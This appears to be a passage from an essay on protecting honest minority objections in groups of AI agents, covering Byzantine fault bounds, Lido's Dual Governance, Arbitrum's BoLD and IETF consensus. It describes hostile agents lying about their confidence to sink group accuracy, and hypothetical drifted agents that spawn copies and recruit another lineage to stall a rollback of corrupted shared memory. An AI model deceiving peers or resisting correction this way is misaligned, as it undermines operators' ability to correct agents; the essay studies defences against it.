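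Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, object that CP-WBFT relies on agents to report their own confidence honestly. They tested it with four strong honest agents, two weaker honest ones and one hostile agent, which gave a weak model's answers and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. On 30 common-sense questions, with GPT-5 as the strong model and all the agents connected, the agents' average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, where they used smaller models, it fell from 61.9% to zero. This one agent, by lying about its confidence, did far more damage than the six weak agents in the original experiment.

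Using the probe instead of stated confidence would not fully answer this objection in an open group, because whoever runs an agent could report a false reading.

Lee and colleagues propose an alternative in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers, discards up to a set number of those it rates below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. On the common-sense questions, average accuracy stayed at about 69.5%. In a harder test, four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol worked on competition mathematics problems alongside three hostile agents. After discussion, a majority of the honest agents had the right answer on 93.3% of the problems, compared with 10.0% under CP-WBFT.

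Three of the seven agents (43%) were hostile, well above the classical limit. But the four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had solved every problem correctly before the discussion began. Lee and colleagues' method limited the harm from talking to the hostile agents, but the honest agents would have done better without the discussion.

### Why accuracy does not refute the one-third bound

High accuracy under attack doesn't contradict the classical result, because the tests measured whether agents answered correctly, and the classical result is about whether they can agree. An agent that can solve a maths problem alone can keep the right answer even if all the others are hostile. But the agents choosing between Monday's and Tuesday's backups must restore the same one, though either might be acceptable, and they learn each other's choices only from messages that may be false.

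The bound also covers the worst case. In a group that is too small, some behaviour by the faulty members will break safety or liveness, and surviving one kind of attack can't disprove that. Lee and colleagues tested one hostile strategy in groups of seven and nine agents, and even in their most successful test, the honest agents' majority vote was wrong on about one problem in 30. Xu and Ounis note that methods of this kind aren't consensus protocols in the fault-tolerance sense, because they don't produce a single certified outcome.

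Some systems can tolerate more than a third of their members being faulty, but they rely on stronger assumptions. In Jo's design, one group of agents writes answers and another scores them. The system combines the scores using a type of median, which a minority of extreme scores can't move very far. It can withstand almost half of each group being hostile, but only if every message arrives within a known time. Castro and Liskov's bound is for networks without that guarantee. A company that runs all its agents in one data centre might be able to provide it, but an open network probably couldn't.

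A faster network wouldn't change the condition for a dissent trigger. If 12 deviant agents and eight honest ones can each object, the 12 can meet any threshold that the eight can meet, even if every message arrives instantly. Better models could help by checking factual claims, such as whether a backup is corrupt, without relying on a count. But if the eight object because they think a week of good work is worth more than removing the bad notes, there may be no right answer to check.

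## Protections that yield little when abused

Even if a false bloc can reach any threshold that an honest minority can reach, the designer can limit what the bloc gains by doing so. In the memory example, the rule could keep the pause short, make it hard to repeat, and stop the bad notes from doing harm in the meantime. Nobody has to know which objectors are genuine for these limits to work. But the limits apply to honest objectors too, so each one weakens the protection.

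### A delay that grows with opposition

The most direct limit is a maximum length for the delay. Lido, a service on the Ethereum blockchain, has worked one out in unusual detail. People deposit ether, Ethereum's currency, and receive tokens as a receipt. Lido stakes the ether, locking it up to help secure the blockchain in return for rewards. A separate group, the holders of Lido's governance token, votes on how the service works and could approve changes that hurt depositors, such as higher fees. Depositors can't always leave before such a change takes effect because withdrawals go through a queue that Ethereum processes at a limited rate.

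In mid-2025 Lido's voters adopted a system called Dual Governance by about 53.6 million votes to 20,000, according to the forum thread *LIP-28 Dual Governance*. It lets depositors delay a decision by locking their receipt tokens in a contract. Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance* explains that locking 1% of the tokens starts a delay of 5 to 45 days, depending on the level of opposition. If objectors lock 10%, Lido can't carry out any decision covered by the system until they have withdrawn their money.

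Let R be the percentage of tokens locked. Between 1% and 10%, the formula that sam, pshe and colleagues set out in *Dual Governance mechanism design* (2024) gives a delay, in days, of

5 + (45 − 5) × (R − 1) / (10 − 1)

If depositors lock 5.5% of the tokens, the fraction is 4.5/9, or one half, so the delay is 25 days. Each further percentage point adds about 4.4 days. Lido has since replaced that version of the specification, but its guide gives the same thresholds and range.

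Runtime Verification (2024), a company that checks software with mathematical proofs, reviewed the design and proved that the delay has an upper limit as long as the objectors don't force a mass withdrawal. If they do, the delay depends on how quickly Ethereum processes withdrawals and how quickly the objectors claim their money, which Lido's rules can't limit.

A group of agents could use a similar scale. For example, objections from 5% of the agents might bring a delay of one day, and objections from 20% might bring a delay of five. A small bloc would then get only a small delay, and an attacker would gain less from finding one more objector than if a single threshold triggered the whole delay.

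The drawback for honest objectors is that a majority can wait for the delay to run out, and may be able to exploit the deadline. In an early version of Lido's design, someone who controlled the governing vote could start the delay, wait until it was almost over, and then submit a harmful proposal, leaving depositors only a short notice period to respond. The April 2024 version dealt with this by extending the delay whenever the voters submitted a new proposal.

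### Tokens instead of identities

Lido's formula weights objectors by stake, so an objector gains nothing by splitting a holding across accounts. Ten accounts that lock 0.55% each get the same 25-day delay as one account that locks 5.5%.

Wealth does help, since one depositor with 2% of the tokens can start a delay alone, while thousands of small depositors who hold 0.9% between them can't.

Rules that reduce the influence of wealth tend to make splitting advantageous again. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a system in which the people affected by a deployed AI agent decide whether it may keep running by contributing a special currency for or against it. The system takes the square root of each contribution, adds up the roots on each side, and squares each total. In the paper's example, five supporters contribute 4 each, which counts as (5 × 2)² = 100. One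 objector contributes 36, which counts as 36, so the supporters win although they contributed only 20 in total.

But if the objector could split the 36 among nine identities, each would contribute 4, and the objection would count as (9 × 2)² = 324. Chandra and colleagues avoid this by assuming that another system has already verified every participant as a distinct human. They also give the governed agent no vote on its own future.

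AI agents usually have no deposit to lock, but an operator could give each principal a fixed number of objection credits to divide among its agents. A principal would then gain no credits by starting more copies. A principal with many legitimate agents would have to choose which objections to support, and someone would still have to verify who the principals are.

### What a nuisance has to pay

People discussing Lido's design worried about griefing, which means obstructing others for no direct profit. In the thread *LDO+stETH dual governance (continuation)*, one participant warned that competitors might use a low threshold to slow Lido down. A designer replied that locking 1% would delay decisions by only eight days under the values proposed at the time, and that regular votes happened at most once a month.

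When another participant asked what penalty there was for freezing the system, the designer answered that an objector who freezes it temporarily loses only the opportunity to use the tokens elsewhere. That loss may be modest, because locked tokens continue to earn staking rewards. When Runtime Verification reviewed the system, Lido held about $33 billion, so 1% was worth $330 million. If locking the tokens cost their owner 3% a year in lost opportunities, an eight-day delay would cost about $217,000, which a competitor that already owned the tokens might consider worth paying.

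The same worry came up before the 2025 vote, when a participant in the LIP-28 thread asked whether one depositor could hold up a useful decision. The reply was that even a delay requires a lot of capital, and that urgent decisions shouldn't depend on the main voting process. *Dual Governance*, a note by Lido's analysts, reports that two outside research teams found no significant new ways to attack the service under the chosen values.

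The designers considered making it easier to object by letting depositors prove how many tokens they owned without locking them. They rejected the change because they thought it would allow an almost free attack. AI agents likewise lose nothing by objecting unless the rule makes them give something up.

### When the same people object again

Limiting the length of a delay achieves little if the bloc can start another as soon as the first ends. Sam and colleagues describe how an attacker could have done this in an earlier version of Lido's design. The attacker would borrow enough tokens to start a delay, lock them, unlock them and repay the loan in a single transaction, then repeat the process each time a delay ended. In response, the designers required objectors to keep their tokens locked for at least five hours and set a minimum time between delays.

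They also added a five-hour cooldown after each delay, during which Lido can carry out pending decisions whatever the objectors do. As sam and colleagues explain, this stops anyone with just over 1% of the tokens from blocking decisions forever without leaving the service. Objectors who reach 10% can block decisions for longer, but they have to leave, and Lido locks their money for 60 to 180 days. The lock grows by 15 days each time objectors force another mass withdrawal in a row.

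A very rich holder could still force one withdrawal after another. To prepare for this, Lido changed its settings to let voters raise the minimum locking time from five hours to as much as 48 days. Lido acknowledged that even 48 days would make the attack harder but not impossible.

Under the cooldown, honest depositors can't stop a determined majority, but they can take their money elsewhere. This is a poor model for the shared memory. An honest agent that left the group could no longer protect the notes, and an operator wouldn't want drifted agents to leave with the corrupted notes and their access to tools.

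A better rule for such a group is one review per issue. Everyone with an objection to the rollback submits it to the same review, and the operator can then resubmit the same proposal without facing another pause. However, somebody may find important evidence too late. A bloc could also deliberately use up the review by submitting a weak objection before honest agents had finished their checks. The rule should therefore let new evidence reopen the case, but only allow another pause after a quick check that the evidence is new. A substantially different proposal should also get its own review, or the majority could win approval for a harmless version and then change it.

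### How BoLD pools challenges

The rollup Arbitrum faced a similar problem with repeated challenges. Its older system settled disputes through two-party contests. Someone willing to lose one deposit after another could make an honest validator fight a long series of contests, each of which could add about a week of delay. Partly for this reason, Arbitrum allowed only approved validators to take part.

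In 2025 Arbitrum introduced BoLD, short for Bounded Liquidity Delay, which handles all the rival claims in one dispute. Each claim commits its supporters to a full history of the computation. The protocol repeatedly narrows a disagreement to a smaller part of that history, until only one step remains for the main blockchain to check. An honest validator can make the same moves against every opponent at once, and other honest validators can continue the defence. BoLD limits the total delay to roughly two challenge periods of about a week each, however many false challengers there are.

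Honest validators still need money for deposits and computing during the dispute, though they should get it back if they win. BoLD also depends on every step having one correct result that a machine can check. A group of agents can pool its objections in the same way, but settling some objections will require judgement.

### Charging for failed objections

False challengers in BoLD lose their deposits, and a dissent protection could likewise require a deposit that an agent loses if its objection fails. This would discourage a principal from starting copies just to object. But sincere dissenters are often wrong too. In the Minority Sentinel experiment, a lone dissenter was right only 25.5% of the time. An agent with that record that loses a deposit of 1 for each failed objection would need a reward of about 2.9 for each successful one to break even (0.745 / 0.255). With no reward, it would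 lose 0.745 on average each time it objected.

A deposit also hurts small principals more than rich ones. If the reviewers make the same mistake as the majority, honest dissenters lose money even when they are right. The operator could reduce these problems by charging only for invented evidence or for repeating a claim that a review has already answered. Honest mistakes would then cost nothing, even when a bloc of copies made them, so the other limits would have to contain the bloc.

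Sam and colleagues suggest a possible extension that puts the cost on the majority. If many depositors oppose a decision, its supporters must post a bond that grows with the opposition. They lose the bond if the voters later cancel the decision or enough objectors leave. This would discourage a majority from overriding honest dissent, but a false bloc could also use it to make a sound decision expensive.

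### Randomly chosen reviewers

A bloc gains more from a pause if its own members can judge the objection. Suppose a panel of seven agents decides whether to uphold it. If the panel takes volunteers, a bloc of 12 can fill every seat. If the operator draws seven of the 100 agents at random, the bloc will have a majority only about 0.4% of the time. The operator should draw the panel after the bloc objects, so the bloc can't wait for a favourable one.

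A random panel may not understand the objection. If eight of the 100 agents look after the backups, 55% of panels will include none of them, so the specialists need a way to present evidence even when they have no vote.

Random selection also doesn't remove shared errors. If 40 of the agents run the same faulty model, they will have a majority on about 28% of panels. Limiting each lineage to one or two seats per panel would help if the operator can tell which agents are related.

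### Containing the harm during a review

A bloc gains little from a pause that the operator can make harmless, even if the review takes a while. Lido has a form of this protection for emergencies. A committee can pause parts of the service, normally for a fixed time, if someone finds a serious flaw. With Dual Governance, an attacker might object to the repair and delay it until the pause expires. Lido's *gate seal* documentation describes an additional mechanism that keeps the affected part paused for as long as the decision process requires. In the 2024 design, the committee could use its power only once before voters had to re-elect it.

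For the shared memory, the operator could first save the last clean backup where automatic deletion won't reach it. It could then stop the agents from acting on the disputed notes and, as with a flagged bloc, prevent the drifted agents from starting copies while the reviewers hear their objection.

These measures should be reversible. If the disputed notes are accurate, freezing them for five days causes some of the harm an honest objector was trying to prevent. The measures should apply only to the disputed material and the agents under correction, not to everyone who objects. Otherwise an honest agent would lose the tools it needs to object.

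Interim measures can also block each other. In Lido's design, a mass withdrawal has to finish before Lido can carry out new decisions. If the emergency committee has paused withdrawals, the mass withdrawal can't finish, so Lido can't carry out a decision to end the pause. The designers therefore added a tiebreaker committee, which can carry out decisions voters have already approved.

A separate emergency committee can switch off Dual Governance if five of its seven members agree. This power protects depositors against faults in the new system, but it also lets five people remove the depositors' protection. The committee's powers were due to expire in June 2026, and a proposal that year sought to extend them to June 2027.

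### Reasons instead of numbers

Under all these limits, who gets a hearing still depends on a count of objectors or their tokens. A group could instead ask whether anyone has raised a problem that the others haven't answered. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, works roughly this way, as Pete Resnick described in RFC 7282, *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014). Participants sometimes hum for or against a proposal to show the chair how the room feels, but the hum is supposed to start the discussion of objections, not decide the outcome.

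The IETF aims for rough consensus, which requires the group to address every objection but not necessarily to accommodate it. Suppose one engineer points out that a proposed standard would overload networks. If nobody has an answer, the objection stands even if 100 others support the proposal. If the group examines the problem and has good reasons to accept it, the work can proceed even if the engineer still disagrees. Resnick argues that five people in favour and 100 against can be rough consensus, if the 100 only repeat an objection the group has already answered.

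This would protect a single honest agent better than a 10% threshold, and 12 copies making the same bad argument would have no advantage over one copy making it. The reviewer also wouldn't need to ask why the objectors had joined, which the court had to ask in the Dee Valley case.

The approach gives a lot of power to whoever decides that an objection has been answered. IETF participants can appeal a chair's decision, and a group of agents would need a similar appeal process. The group would also need to limit how many new arguments each principal can submit, since a language model can produce plausible objections much faster than a person can answer them. That limit might force an honest agent to leave out a valid point. An agent that notices a real problem but can't explain it well may also get no protection.

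### How much a bare disagreement counts

If the reviewers are language models, they may respond to the number of voices as well as to their arguments. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, on 400 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly by itself. Before answering, it saw messages from three other models that all argued for the same wrong answer. The paper used the model's internal activations to estimate how often it switched to that answer.

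They then replaced one of the three with a dissenter that argued for the right answer. In another version, the dissenter disagreed and named the right answer but gave no reasons. The table gives the share of questions on which the model moved to the wrong answer.

| How the messages appeared | No dissenter | Dissenter with reasons | Dissenter without reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a user's message | 75.75% | 5.25% | 13.25% |
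| As the model's own earlier replies | 97.75% | 24.50% | 34.75% |
| As results from a tool | 97.75% | 44.25% | 55.25% |

In a user's message, a reasoned dissent reduced the errors by 70.5 percentage points and a bare one by 62.5. Across the three formats, a bare dissent had about 80% to 90% of the effect of a reasoned one. A weakly argued dissent reduced the errors less than a bare one in two of the formats. Kumarappan and Mujoo interpret this as poor arguments diluting the disagreement.

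One dissenter was enough to break a false consensus, which is encouraging for a lone honest agent. But the dissenter was always right, and the model could already answer the questions correctly, so a short reminder may have been all it needed. A bare objection might have less effect on a reviewer that couldn't judge the claim for itself.

Other tests in the same study suggest that false claims can also be effective without supporting arguments. When the prompt stated that a wrong answer was correct, without giving reasons or involving other models, the model switched to that answer on 64% of the questions. Argument quality mattered in some formats. The error rate fell from 75.75% to 30.25% when the three wrong models argued badly in a user's message, but bad arguments worked as well as good ones when the messages appeared as tool results.

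The dissenter tests used one small model, and a stronger reviewer might pay more attention to reasons. Still, an operator can avoid much of the risk by combining duplicate objections before an AI reviewer sees them. The reviewer would then see each claim once, with its evidence, but not how many agents made it.

### The 100 agents and the second lineage

Suppose the two drifted agents and their nine copies can't trigger a pause under the weighted count, so they persuade a second lineage of seven agents that the backup is corrupt. The bloc now has 18 members and about 13% of the total weight, above the 10% it needs. The weighting has failed even though every agent's identity and ancestry are recorded correctly.

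Suppose a bloc of agents submits 20 objections to a rollback, and each review takes five days. If the operator reviews them one at a time, the rollback waits 100 days, but the last clean backup is due for automatic deletion in seven days. Pooling the objections into one five-day review lets the rollback go ahead two days before the deletion date. The operator also saves the backup at the start, in case the review overruns.

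Reviewers who pool 20 objections should still read all of them. Suppose 13 objections are that the backup is corrupt, six are that the group would lose good work, and one is that the rollback would delete a particular client's records. The reviewers then have three claims to answer. They restore the backup on a separate machine and find that it works. They compare it with the current memory and list the useful notes to copy across. They also find that the client's records exist only in the current memory, so the operator saves those before the rollback.

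The one objection about the client's records changes the plan more than the 13 objections about the backup, and the reviewers don't need to know whether a drifted agent raised that one. If they haven't finished after five days, the rollback goes ahead. The operator keeps a copy of the current memory so that it can reverse the decision if a later finding warrants it.

The bloc has stopped the agents from acting on the disputed notes for five days. It can still object to the next decision, and pooling won't help if it objects to 20 unrelated ones. The operator could review those objections at the same time, if it has enough reviewers, or allow the same agents to trigger only two pauses a month. That limit would hold the bloc to ten days of delay a month, but an honest minority would have no pauses left if the majority proposed a third harmful change.
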